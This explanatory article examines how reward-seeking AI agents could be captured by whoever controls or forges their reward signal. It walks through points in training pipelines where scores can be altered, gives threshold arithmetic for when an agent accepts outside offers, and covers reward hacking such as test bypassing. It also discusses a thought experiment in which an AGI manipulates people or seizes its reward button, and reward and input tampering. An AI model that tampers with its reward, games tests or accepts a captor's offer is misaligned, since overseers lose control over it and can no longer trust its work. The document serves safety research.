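# Capture of reward-seeking AI agents by whoever controls their reward signal

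## Reward-seeking agents and the systems that issue their reward

A reward-seeking agent is an AI system that represents whatever scores its behaviour and chooses the actions it believes will score well. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers score a model's attempts at tasks and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. One of several worries AI safety researchers have about such agents is capture, in which someone other than the agent's legitimate overseers redirects it by issuing, forging or promising reward. The captor could be an outside attacker, an employee of the developer or another AI system. How feasible capture is depends a good deal on where the reward comes from and who can access it before it reaches the agent.

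### From an attempt to a change in the weights

A language model is a large network of numbers, called weights, that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning changes the weights according to how well the model does at tasks. Coding is the easiest example to follow because tests can score the model's work. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes part of the system that Amazon runs for this purpose. In two weeks it served 122 training runs and created 3.1 million sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where a model can run commands.

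Suppose the task is to fix a calendar program that rejects 29 February. The model receives the bug report and a copy of the program's code in a sandbox. During its attempt, it reads files, runs commands and edits the code over many turns until it stops. Software around the model records every token it produces and the probability the model gave that token, because the training step needs both. The trainer (the program in charge of the run) then extracts the changes to the code, called the patch, and applies them to a clean copy in a second sandbox. There a grader, here a program that runs the task's tests, produces a score that serves as the reward. In *Li$^{2}$SAO* (2026), the score is 1 if the patch makes every previously failing test pass and breaks none that passed before, and 0 otherwise.

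The model usually attempts the same task several times, and the trainer compares the results. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) gives a common formula:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes an attempt's tokens more probable if its "advantage", $A_i$, is positive and less probable if it is negative. Barber and Denain point out that the model learns nothing from a task when every attempt passes or every attempt fails.

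In a hypothetical example, an agent makes eight attempts at the calendar bug, and two of them work. The average score is 0.25, so each working fix has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If somebody changes the score of one failure from 0 to 1, its advantage becomes about +1.29, because the formula does not take into account where a score came from. Training then strengthens the behaviour that it would otherwise have weakened. The advantage of each real fix also drops to about +1.29.

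In this procedure, the score goes to the training program, which then changes the model's weights. The model never reads the score. During an attempt, an agent can therefore pursue reward only by acting on its beliefs about what the grader will score highly. It has to form those beliefs from its instructions, the files it can see and whatever earlier training left in its weights.

### Who can change the score

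Task authors are the first to influence the reward, long before any training run. Barber and Denain found that specialised startups, data vendors with contract staff and the AI companies' own teams all write tasks, and that software firms probably help to build some around their own products. A task consists of a prompt and a grader, so its author decides which behaviour earns reward. Errors are common. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) reports that a check of 14,601 task environments before training marked 6.9% as invalid, most of them because they failed a test of their own starting state. Yan and colleagues found that an empty patch passed two tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of bug reports. An author could also deliberately write a task that rewards behaviour other than what it appears to test.

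The agent can also affect its reward, because it produces the files the grader uses. One of Amazon's earlier agents used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests, and the trainer now leaves such files out of the patch. An agent that can read the tests can also write code that passes them without solving the problem, so the system in *Train What You Deploy* adds the tests to the sandbox only after the agent has finished.

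A grader's verdicts can depend on its surroundings, even when the grader is a plain test program. Yan and colleagues ran 500 reference patches, the known good solutions to their tasks, under different conditions, and 15 of them received different verdicts. Eleven of those changed when the sandbox had no outbound network access, so whoever sets the network rules can alter some scores without opening a test file. In a live check, an unrelated workload on the same machines also managed to run commands inside Amazon's sandboxes. Yan and colleagues note that anyone with such access to a grading sandbox could change its files and the reward. They have since closed that opening, but the service keeps no log of requests that would show whether anyone had used it.

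Much work, such as a report or a set of slides, cannot be scored with tests, so developers may have a second language model judge it against a written rubric. The people who write the rubric and those who trained the judge then have power over the score. Whoever produced the work also has some, because the judge reads the work and may believe a false claim or follow an instruction in it. Human raters are an older source of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers typically train a "reward model" on these comparisons to issue scores in the raters' place. A careless or bribed rater can therefore affect the scores of answers that no person reads.

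Developers are sometimes wrong about what their own graders take into account. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that Anthropic disclosed. In about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, the reward code had access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The same error had already affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It was accidental, but if a fault in the reward code can persist through three models, a small deliberate change might last as long.

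In the system that *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes, finished attempts and their rewards enter a data buffer after grading. The trainer reads them from the buffer, then sends new weights to the servers that run the model. Anyone who can write to the buffer can replace a score after an honest grader has assigned it. Engineers often keep a second copy of the reward in log files, but Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, has pointed out that changing only the logged number does not reinforce the behaviour being rewarded. Someone with access only to the logs can mislead the engineers, and perhaps an agent that relies on the logs, but cannot change the weights.

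The training code is the last part of the system to affect the reward. It determines which attempts count. In *Li$^{2}$SAO*, for example, it drops attempts that failed because a sandbox would not start. It also contains the formula that turns scores into updates, and an edit to that formula can reverse the effect of a score while every stored value stays correct.

Administrators control all of these steps. Yan and colleagues treat the trainer, the graders and the computing cluster's control software as trusted, and defend against model-written code and other workloads. This is a normal engineering choice, but it lets whoever controls the trusted parts set any reward. That person could also edit the model's weights directly.

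### What reward-seeking means

The systems that issue reward exist whether or not the model has any notion of them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This degree can vary with the situation, so a model might reason about graders on coding tasks that resemble its training but hardly at all in ordinary chat. They use "grader" more broadly than most earlier work does, to also include the scoring of tests after training and the monitors that watch a model in use.

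In the calendar example, one model might repair the date because the user wants a working calendar, and another because it expects hidden tests to check 29 February. Their patches and scores are identical, so training strengthens both models equally. If both believed that the grader looks only at how tidy the code is, the first would still fix the bug, but the second might tidy the code and leave the calendar broken. Anyone trying to capture a model through its reward needs its actions to depend on its beliefs about the grader in this way. They can do so even if the model doesn't reason explicitly about reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says of a closely related motive that most of the reasoning can be "cached", as long as the system behaves as though it had that motive.

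Reward hacking, which people often confuse with reward-seeking, means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Højmark and colleagues treat it as a specific strategy and reward-seeking as a general tendency. For example, a model may have learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" whenever it meets them, a narrow habit that requires no concept of a grader. A much simpler agent, trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, had no concept of reward, yet it circled endlessly and crashed into targets for points instead of finishing the race. Announcing a new reward would not redirect the test-skipping model, because it skips tests regardless of what it is told about the grader. A reward-seeker may never hack anything, provided that its graders reward the right behaviour and it judges them correctly.

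Training might produce the motive to seek reward because, as Højmark and colleagues argue, keeping track of the grader earns high reward under almost any scoring rule. Critics hold that reward shapes habits without becoming a goal. Redwood Research takes seriously the possibility that training produces this motive but considers it far from certain.

A terminal reward-seeker wants reward or the grader's approval as an end in itself. An instrumental reward-seeker wants approval in order to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding a change to its weights or by gaining influence later. Redwood Research uses "reward-seeker" only for the terminal kind and counts agents of the instrumental kind as "schemers". The two kinds look the same as long as a grader is watching and its verdict has consequences. *Fitness-Seekers* describes an "honest test" that would in theory separate them, in which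 developers truthfully offer the AI full control of its own training in an isolated container. An agent that cares only about present reward would set its reward to the maximum, even knowing that the developers may then refuse to deploy it. An agent with a long-term goal has a reason to decline so that it can keep hiding that goal. Redwood Research concedes that in practice the AI may not believe the offer.

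"Present reward" means reward on the current episode, and an episode is the set of actions that share a reward. In the calendar task, the episode runs from the first file the model opens to its last edit, because a single score covers all of that work. An episode can be shorter or longer than a conversation. If the developers go on to ask the model to check its own patch for mistakes, and score the check separately, the check is a separate episode. Work from several conversations can also form a single episode if it receives one joint score. An agent that cares only about present reward has no reason to pursue reward in other episodes. It also has little time to do anything elaborate if it expects to be scored after one small task, and far more if it believes its whole deployment is one episode.

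Some training gives rewards at several points along the way. It then strengthens each action in proportion to its return, the sum of the rewards from that point on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Redwood Research suggests that an agent trained this way might care only about the return on its current action, not about the rest of the episode. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of the episode. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), every action then has the same return, so such an agent would behave just like one that seeks reward on the episode.

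### When no grader may be present

In deployment, when the model does real work for users, there may be no score at all. It is unclear what a reward-seeker would do then. Højmark and colleagues say that the approval it was tracking becomes undefined, so nothing ties its behaviour to what its developers intend. Redwood Research also sees ambiguity, but expects developers to reduce it, possibly by continuing to train the model on its work in deployment. The model would then still have a grader and a reward to seek.

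Without such training, the outcome depends on how the agent handles uncertainty about whether it is in training. Suppose it is working in a customer's code and thinks there is a 2% chance that the session is part of training. What Redwood Research calls a conditioning agent acts as if the session were training, however strong the evidence against it. It imagines the most likely way that could be true and does what would score well in that case. A non-conditioning agent gives its desire for reward only the weight that a 2% chance warrants, so its behavior depends largely on its other motives, which could be concern for the customer or a wish for long-term power.

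One argument is that training favours conditioning, because an agent that relaxes whenever it thinks it is outside training will sometimes be wrong and lose reward. But this pressure may be weak. If the model is more confident that it is in deployment once it is actually deployed than it ever was during training, then training never penalised what it would do at that level of confidence.

A conditioning agent, which acts as if its actions will be scored, is considerably easier to capture than a non-conditioning one. It remains open to claims about what the training grader rewards, even in a customer's office where no grader exists. A forger would first have to persuade a non-conditioning agent that its actions there will be scored.

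## The argument that control of reward gives control of the agent

The argument that someone could capture a reward-seeking agent by issuing, forging or promising reward has four premises:

1. The agent chooses the action that it expects to earn the most reward.
2. It has no separate loyalty to its developer that would hold it back.
3. Someone other than the developer can change what it expects to earn.
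4. The change is large enough to outweigh what the developer offers.

If all four premises are true, the agent does what the other party wants, provided that party ties the reward to a particular action. A reward that arrives whatever the agent does gives it no reason to change course. Premise 1, read strictly, already implies premise 2, since an agent that chooses only by expected reward does not act out of loyalty. But real models probably have other motives besides reward, and the strength of those motives then matters.

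### The reward button

Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* (2025) presents a thought experiment about nearly the simplest system that could satisfy the premises. The system is a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns roughly as Byrnes thinks the brain does. It learns which situations are good and plans how to bring them about. Its programmers write the code that issues reward, and they could connect that code to a physical button on a wall. Byrnes expects that after a few presses the AGI would want the button pressed, much as an addict wants a drug. The programmers could then give it almost any task by promising a press when the task is done.

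He attaches several conditions. The AGI has to experience some button presses, just as people get addicted to drugs by taking them, not by hearing about them. It should already understand the world fairly well, and it should see each press, perhaps on a video feed, so that it connects the press with the reward that follows. Other drives, such as curiosity, must be absent or weaker than the drive for button presses. The programmers also need a track record of pressing the button when they said they would.

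Such an AGI could do a lot of useful work. In Byrnes's example, its owner gives it $100,000 and promises to press the reward button if he can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. He waits a year after the withdrawal before pressing the button, so that lawyers and accountants can look for crimes. He needs no special skill at supervising AI to do this. Byrnes also considers asking the AGI for a better method of alignment (making an AI want what its developers intend) and rewarding a second copy for finding faults in the first copy's plan.

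He still calls it "a terrible plan". The AGI cares about the button being pressed, not about anyone's long-term interests, so once it is capable enough it may find it easier to manipulate the person at the button, or to seize the button, than to do the work. It would then have a reason to get rid of people who might disconnect it. Its alignment plan might convince the programmers but not work. The copy that criticises the plan offers limited protection, because both copies would gain from taking over the buttons together.

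Byrnes mostly worries about the AGI taking the button for itself, but a human thief could use the button too. A rival might break into the building, lock the programmers out and appear on the video feed with his hand on the button, offering a press in return for the company's research. The AGI would have no evidence that he keeps his promises, but one press would provide much of that evidence. It might still refuse if it had learned to want presses only from its own programmers. Byrnes thinks it is hard to predict how such a desire would generalise. The AGI might want people to press the button, or it might be satisfied with a robot that does so.

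Byrnes wants the AGI's other drives to be weak or absent so that they cannot override its desire for button presses. Loyalty to the programmers would be one of those drives. This condition makes the AGI dependable for its owners, but it also removes a reason the AGI might have had to refuse to obey a thief who takes the button.

### How far language models fit the premises

Nobody has built Byrnes's AGI, and today's language models learn differently, but there is some evidence that premise 1 can hold for them. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents to change what copies of a late training snapshot of OpenAI's o3 model believed about its grader. A copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task broke an explicit promise in order to finish it 87% of the time, compared with 9% for a copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty. However, the snapshot had received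 no safety training, and the result covers only the kind of task they tested.

Premise 1 also fits some reward-seekers better than others. An instrumental reward-seeker would turn down any reward that required it to give up its underlying goal, so a captor would have to persuade it that changing sides also served that goal.

The o3 result also bears on premise 2, because the documents included the views of OpenAI's leadership. The copy that broke its promise 87% of the time had learned that the leadership preferred honesty, so whatever loyalty it had to its developer was too weak to make it keep the promise in most cases. Safety training is meant to strengthen that loyalty. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) predicts that much of the danger will come from models that are only partly reward-seeking and otherwise benign. Premise 2 as stated is false of such models, and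 the question becomes how much reward it takes to overcome their better motives.

Premise 3 is easiest to satisfy for someone who really controls the scores. Others have to forge evidence of reward or promise it, and a promise only works if the agent believes it. Byrnes quotes a passage from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) about an AI that doubts its operators because they might change their minds, raise the standard, fail to notice that it had done its part, or become unable to deliver the reward. An AI would have even more reason to doubt a stranger, which gives an advantage to a developer with a long record of honest scoring. But Redwood Research argues that a promise from someone who looks likely to end up in power would probably be credible, because rewarding an AI would take almost none of that person's resources. The reward could even come long after the action.

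### When an offer outweighs honest work

Premise 4 is a matter of arithmetic. Let reward run from 0 to 1, and let honest work pay 0.55 on average, perhaps because the agent expects its code to pass the tests 55% of the time. An outsider offers a reward of 1 for doing something else. If the outsider doesn't honour the offer, the agent gets only 0.1, because it has neglected its task. When the agent's credence in the offer (the probability it gives to being paid) is $p$, accepting is worth

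$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0.1$$

This is more than 0.55 when $p$ is above 0.5. In general, if honest work pays $h$, an honoured offer pays $w$ and a broken one pays $l$, the agent switches when its credence exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{h - l}{w - l}$$

The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements of any model.

| Situation | Honest work ($h$) | Offer honoured ($w$) | Offer broken ($l$) | Switching threshold ($p^*$) |
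|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate task | 0.55 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Easy task | 0.95 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| Hard task | 0.25 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Small extra request | 0.55 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Unbounded reward | 0.55 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.00045 |

An agent is most open to offers when its task is hard. The agent that fixed the calendar bug in only two of its eight attempts can expect a reward of 0.25 from honest work, so it would switch at a credence of about one in six. The threshold also drops when an attempt is going badly, so an agent might refuse an offer at the start and accept the same one an hour later. Redwood Research observes that current models seem particularly likely to misbehave on ambitious or impossible tasks, perhaps because they can't succeed without cheating. These models also have little to lose by giving up on honest work, though no outsider is making them an offer.

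A captor can also lower the threshold by asking for less. If the agent can fix the calendar and secretly add one line of code for the captor, it keeps most of its ordinary reward even if the captor doesn't deliver the promised reward. If the agent would still receive 0.5 in that case, a 10% credence that the captor will deliver is enough for it to accept the offer.

Punishment does little for the developer in this example, because reward cannot go below 0. Cutting the reward for a broken offer from 0.1 to 0 raises the first threshold only from 0.50 to 0.55. Setting the reward for honest work at 0.95 instead raises the threshold to 0.94. Redwood Research uses the term "satiation" for a version of this second approach, in which developers give the AI most of what it seeks as long as it appears to cooperate. But the AI may then do less useful work, because it has little more to gain by trying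 harder.

Bostrom's passage contains a similar idea, in which an AI would get 99% of its maximum satisfaction from its first reward token, 99% of what remained from the second, and so on. All the later tokens together would be worth so little compared with the next one that the AI would not accept even a small extra risk of losing the next one to get them.

If reward has no upper limit, an agent would accept a large enough offer even if it thought the reward was very unlikely to arrive. An agent offered 1,000 would accept if it thought it had better than about a 1 in 2,200 chance of receiving it. A test program that scores patches 0 or 1 can't give that much, though someone who can edit stored scores might enter the number. Under the group formula that many trainers use, a single reward of 1,000 among seven zeros has an advantage of about +2.65, the same as a single reward of 1. An agent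 that wants its behaviour strengthened therefore gains nothing from the larger number, but one that cares about the number itself might still be tempted.

### Where capture ends

Bribery is the most natural comparison for capture, but a bribe works on someone who wanted money before being hired. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who posts online as TurnTrout, objects to comparing AI training with paying people because an AI doesn't start out wanting reward and is simply updated by it. Capture is possible only if training has also made the agent want reward. An offer of something other than reward can be hard to classify. Suppose an agent seeks reward only to keep developers from changing its weights, and an outsider offers to store a safe copy of them. The offer serves the same purpose for the agent as reward, but it doesn't involve reward, so it is bribery rather than capture, and protecting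 the reward signal would not stop it.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its rules, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as fiction. A message claiming that the graders give full marks for obeying it is hard to classify. The model may obey because it expects the marks, which is capture by counterfeit reward, or because it obeys forceful messages in general, which is an ordinary jailbreak. A tester could distinguish the two by attributing the same request to someone with no power over the model's score. If the model obeys just as often, its beliefs about reward were not the cause.

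Someone who steals a model's weights can run a copy, while the original keeps working for its developer. If the thief gets a reward-seeking copy to work by promising it high scores, that is also capture, because the thief is not its legitimate overseer. Capturing the original can be worse for the developer, since the original may have access to the company's code and computers.

A hidden loyalty is a trained disposition to serve someone in secret that does not depend on further reward. An insider could create one, deliberately or not, by spending weeks giving high scores to actions that favoured him. At first the agent might favour him only because it expected those scores, which would be capture. But training on those scores would also strengthen the behaviour. If the agent kept favouring him after learning that he had lost access to the scores, he would have created a hidden loyalty.

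### Whether reward becomes a goal

The best-known objection to premise 1 comes from Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which argues that reward strengthens the thoughts and habits that led to it and does not automatically become something the agent wants. Turner imagines a person who presses a button each time an AI puts trash in a can. The AI is thinking about the trash and the can when the reward arrives, so those thoughts get stronger. When the AI later finds out about the button, it has no history of acting to get it pressed. It can also foresee that pressing the button would make it care less about trash, which gives it a reason to leave the button alone. Someone who stole the button and offered to press it would therefore be offering this AI nothing it wanted.

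Højmark and colleagues expect training to favour reward-seeking because keeping track of the grader helps an agent score well under almost any scoring rule. Turner answers this type of argument by saying that training that selects for reward selects just as strongly for whatever reliably comes with reward, such as trash in the can. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans did not come to want that above all else. Turner concedes that a broad set of tasks might make a difference, because thoughts about reward could get stronger on both mazes and sonnets, while thoughts about mazes would get stronger only on mazes. He adds that training would still select just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities. Much of the disagreement is about how these two pressures compare, and language models train on a very wide range of tasks.

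Turner's position also allows for more capture than his essay's title suggests, because he expects generally intelligent agents to have weaker, secondary values around reward, and a weak value can still decide a close choice. His position doesn't contradict Byrnes's either. Turner denies that training automatically makes agents want reward, while Byrnes describes how programmers could deliberately make an AGI want button presses. Turner's essay is also limited to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without a learned model of the world to plan with, whereas Byrnes's AGI does plan.

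Language models raise a different problem for the objection, because they are trained on text about reward and AI training before reinforcement learning starts. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen thoughts about reward that the AI already has. In 2022 Turner said he had not analysed this case. He has since become less sceptical that reward-seeking could arise this way, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce an AI that puts reward first.

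*2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* argues that the cheating seen in current models is different from seeking reward. A model that writes the expected test answers into its code may want to pass the tests and not care about the score. One reader doubted that this distinction was natural. Another replied that it might help to draw the chain of causes that leads to reward and ask which link the AI's plans are aimed at. The answer matters a great deal for capture, because whoever writes the tests can redirect a model that wants to pass them, even if it is indifferent to the score stored in the database. Only a model whose plans extend to the stored score would be tempted to edit it.

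Even if Turner is entirely right, control of the reward during training remains useful to an attacker. Someone who sets the scores can gradually build habits into a model that does not seek reward. This requires much of the same access as capture, but differs from it because the model isn't choosing anything for the sake of reward.

### Mixed motives

An agent with other motives may turn down an offer that a pure reward-seeker would take. Suppose loyalty to its developer is worth 0.3 of reward to the agent. On the moderate task, honest work is then worth 0.85 to it, and the switching threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.83. If its loyalty is worth 0.45 or more, no offer capped at 1 can persuade it to switch. This is fairly encouraging, because loyalty can protect the agent without being its strongest motive. Loyalty helps less on the hard task, where the same 0.3 raises the threshold only to 0.50.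 If reward is unbounded, a large enough offer can outweigh any fixed amount of loyalty.

A reader of *Reward button alignment* objected that people addicted to drugs often want to stop wanting them, so an AGI might also treat its craving for the button as foreign and try to remove it. Byrnes replied that addicts feel this way because they have many other drives, and that his plan removes those drives first. If he is right, an AGI would resist the craving only if the developer left some of those drives in place.

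Loyalty also protects the agent only if the agent recognises that an offer conflicts with that loyalty. Adding a line of code may look like routine maintenance, and a captor can claim to speak for the developer. A developer who wants to rely on mixed motives therefore needs an agent that is loyal and good at noticing such conflicts.

### Responsiveness as an advantage

Some properties that make capture possible are useful to the developer while it controls the reward. Redwood Research points out that developers could redirect a reward-seeker with a little training, or perhaps just by describing a new reward in its instructions. They could often satisfy it with few resources, which would make it easier to strike deals with it. A reward-seeking AI that monitors another copy of itself also has no straightforward reason to hide the copy's misbehaviour, since it cares only about its own reward.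 An AI with a fixed long-term goal gives its developers fewer of these advantages.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) compares a reward-seeking AI to a hungry dog. Hunger makes the dog more obedient as long as it thinks obeying is the best way to get food. The dog becomes less helpful if the trainer can't see what it is doing or if there is spilled food nearby. Someone trying to capture the AI is in effect a second person with food, and Redwood accepts that the AI's controllability "cuts both ways".

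One proposed solution is to train AIs to respond only to incentives from their developers. Redwood Research suggests training several copies in situations that look identical, with reward functions designed by different people, and deploying only the copy trained on the developers' version. The AI would have to know about this arrangement and believe it. It could then reason that, if it is the deployed copy, following anyone else's reward would not have earned it reward in training.

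Developers who want to steer an AI by describing its reward need it to believe those descriptions. Redwood recommends that they always tell the truth about reward in at least one "trusted" section of the AI's instructions. An AI that has learned to rely on that section would probably believe an intruder who wrote in it.

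## Real control of the reward and counterfeit reward

An intruder might redirect a reward-seeking agent by writing a false claim about the graders into its instructions, or by changing the stored score before the trainer reads it. The false claim gives the agent no reward, so the intruder has to keep the agent deceived. Changing the score doesn't require this, because it gives the agent real reward under most definitions of the word. The kind of access a captor needs therefore depends on what the agent counts as reward.

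### What the agent counts as reward

Suppose an agent fixes the calendar bug. The grader passes the patch, the log records a 1, the trainer reads a 1, and the update makes the agent's behaviour more probable. An agent could want any one of these events, or high marks from whoever gives them. Training can hardly separate these motives, because the events nearly always happen together. Redwood Research counts an AI as a reward-seeker if it wants the literal reward variable or something just short of it, such as the score a reward model would assign. It expects the motives of real systems to be less clear-cut than either. The differences start to matter when someone interferes with one event but not the others.

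| What the agent counts as reward | What a captor must control | What a forgery does |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's approval | The grader, or the evidence the grader sees | A false report of approval only deceives the agent; approval won by fooling the grader satisfies it |
| The logged score | The log files | An altered entry satisfies it; a fake copy of the log only deceives it |
| The number used in training | The grader, the data buffer or the training code | An altered log or a false message only deceives it |
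| The weight update | The training code or the weights, or a score that reliably moves them | A high score that never leads to an update only deceives it |
| A score from anyone at all | Any way of sending the agent a score | Hardly any score is a forgery, so nearly all of them satisfy it |

An engineer who can edit the logs but not the training data can reward an agent that seeks a high logged reward, but can only deceive one that seeks a high reward in the training data. Redwood Research expects the second kind of agent to overwrite the number used in training if a bug allows it, even if the tests fail and the logged reward stays low. That agent gains nothing from an edited log entry, though it may not know that.

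An agent that wants the weight update is harder to satisfy. Many training methods limit how far one update can change the probability of an action, usually to about 20%, so beyond some point a higher score has no further effect. Redwood Research also describes agents that want a high reward relative to other attempts at the same task. A captor could satisfy such an agent by sabotaging the other attempts. In the calendar example, where two of the eight attempts worked, changing the score of one working fix from 1 to 0 raises the advantage of the other from about +1.73 to about +2.65.

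Influence in deployment is one step beyond the weight update. An agent that wants to be the model its developer deploys would turn down a high score if accepting it might get the agent replaced. Someone trying to capture this agent would need some influence over which model the developer releases.

An agent that values a score from anyone is the easiest to capture, since a user who types "ten out of ten if you do this" is offering a reward it actually wants. It is also the hardest to keep control of, because the developer or a rival captor can just as easily make a better offer.

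### True reward and observed reward

Most formal work on unreliable reward concerns the gap between the reward an agent sees and the reward its designers meant. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions move it between states and each state gives a reward. They add a function that distorts the reward. A corrupt-reward Markov decision process is

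$$\mu = \langle S, A, \mathcal{R}, T, \dot{R}, C \rangle$$

where $S$ is a finite set of states, $A$ a finite set of actions and $\mathcal{R}$ a finite set of rewards between 0 and 1. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $\dot{R}(s)$ is the true reward in state $s$, and the corruption function $C$ turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

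$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, $C$ turns every true reward into 1, and in the rest of the house it leaves the reward unchanged.

They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than a policy that knew exactly which process it was in. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions from what the agent has seen so far.) For a class $\mathcal{M}$ of possible processes, the worst-case regret is the regret in whichever process is worst for that policy. Their "no free lunch" theorem assumes that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that $\mathcal{M}$ includes every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. Then for any policy $\pi$, starting state $s_0$ and time $t$,

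$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, s_0, t) \geq \frac{1}{2} \max_{\check{\pi}} \text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \check{\pi}, s_0, t)$$

In words, no policy can get its worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy there is.

An example with a robot and two rooms shows why. The robot can move freely between the kitchen and the shower, and its sensor reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. The sensor may be right, or it may be exactly wrong, with true rewards of 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the shower. The robot sees the same readings either way. If it spends a fraction $f$ of 100 steps in the shower, it earns $100f$ in the first case and $100(1-f)$ in the second, while an informed robot would earn 100 in both. Its regret is therefore $100(1-f)$ or $100f$, and at least one of these is always 50 or more. Splitting its time equally gives a worst-case regret of exactly 50, while following the sensor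 risks a regret of 100, the maximum possible. The general proof pairs every process with a mirror image of this kind.

Real corruption is usually more limited than this. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider processes in which only a few states are corrupt and most states offer a decent reward. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that treats observed reward purely as evidence about true reward. With ten suspect states, two of them corrupt, both agents can lose 0.9 out of a possible 1 per step in the long run, because neither can find out which states are corrupt. So even an agent that cares only about what its designers meant can be misdirected if its only source of information is a number that someone else has altered.

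Cross-checking can help the robot learn the true reward. Suppose it could learn about both rooms from either room, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether the shower is really so good. If the answers it gets in both rooms match, and at most one room distorts them, they must be true. More generally, an agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe it from a place known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ places when at most $q$ are corrupt, because the uncorrupted ones then form a majority. An agent facing a captor who controls two of its sources would need five. This assumes that the sources fail separately. If five reports all come from the same database entry, someone who can edit that entry can corrupt all five.

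Everitt and colleagues also suggest quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among the options whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of taking the highest. They tested it in a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, and four good tiles worth 0.9 each. After a million steps, a standard learning agent had an average observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.2 had the same observed reward but a true reward of 0.74, although its results varied a great deal between runs. With only one good tile, its true reward fell to 0.38. A captor who offered one very high reward would have less effect on an agent like this, but a captor who knew how it chooses could offer many options with rewards above the threshold.

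### Two kinds of tampering

An agent's reward depends on a program and on the information that program receives, and either can go wrong. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes reward function tampering, which changes the program, its output or the feedback that trains it, from input tampering, which gives the unchanged program false information. A self-driving car would be tampering with the input if it exploited a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and with the reward function if it rewrote the code that checks for arrival.

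Everitt and colleagues analyse both with causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. Solid arrows mark causal influence, while dotted arrows into a square mark what the agent knows when it decides. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. In a simplified diagram, an action $A_1$ affects the next reward $R_2$ by two routes:

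$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

The first route passes through the state of the world, $S_2$, as the designers intend. The second passes through $\Theta_2$, the settings of the reward function. The agent can have a reason to tamper with the settings only if the diagram includes the second route, and even then it may not have one.

The running example is a grid with rocks, diamonds and a user. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. The agent can correct the function by visiting the user, or change its settings directly by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both.

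One remedy is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function, even if that function may later change. It then gains nothing by switching to one that gives higher rewards. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two versions. One foresees that a change to the function would change its own later behaviour, so it protects the current function, avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. The other plans as if its behaviour would never change, so it has no reason to seek or prevent a correction, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

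Another remedy is to have the agent learn what the user intends, using the user's feedback as evidence. In a variant, the agent works out what the reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and then optimises that function. For input tampering, Everitt and colleagues discuss Hibbard's idea of rewarding the agent according to its own beliefs about the world. A car rewarded this way gets no reward from a GPS reading it knows to be false.

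### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes the most extreme case of input tampering. A "delusion box" sits between an idealised agent and its environment, and the agent can program the box to replace anything it observes, including its reward. An agent that seeks reward can set the reward to 1 forever.

It may not be sure that such a box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to having one, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth more than $P$. Not using it is worth less than $P\bar{r} + (1-P)$, even if a world without a box would pay the full 1 at every step. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

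$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

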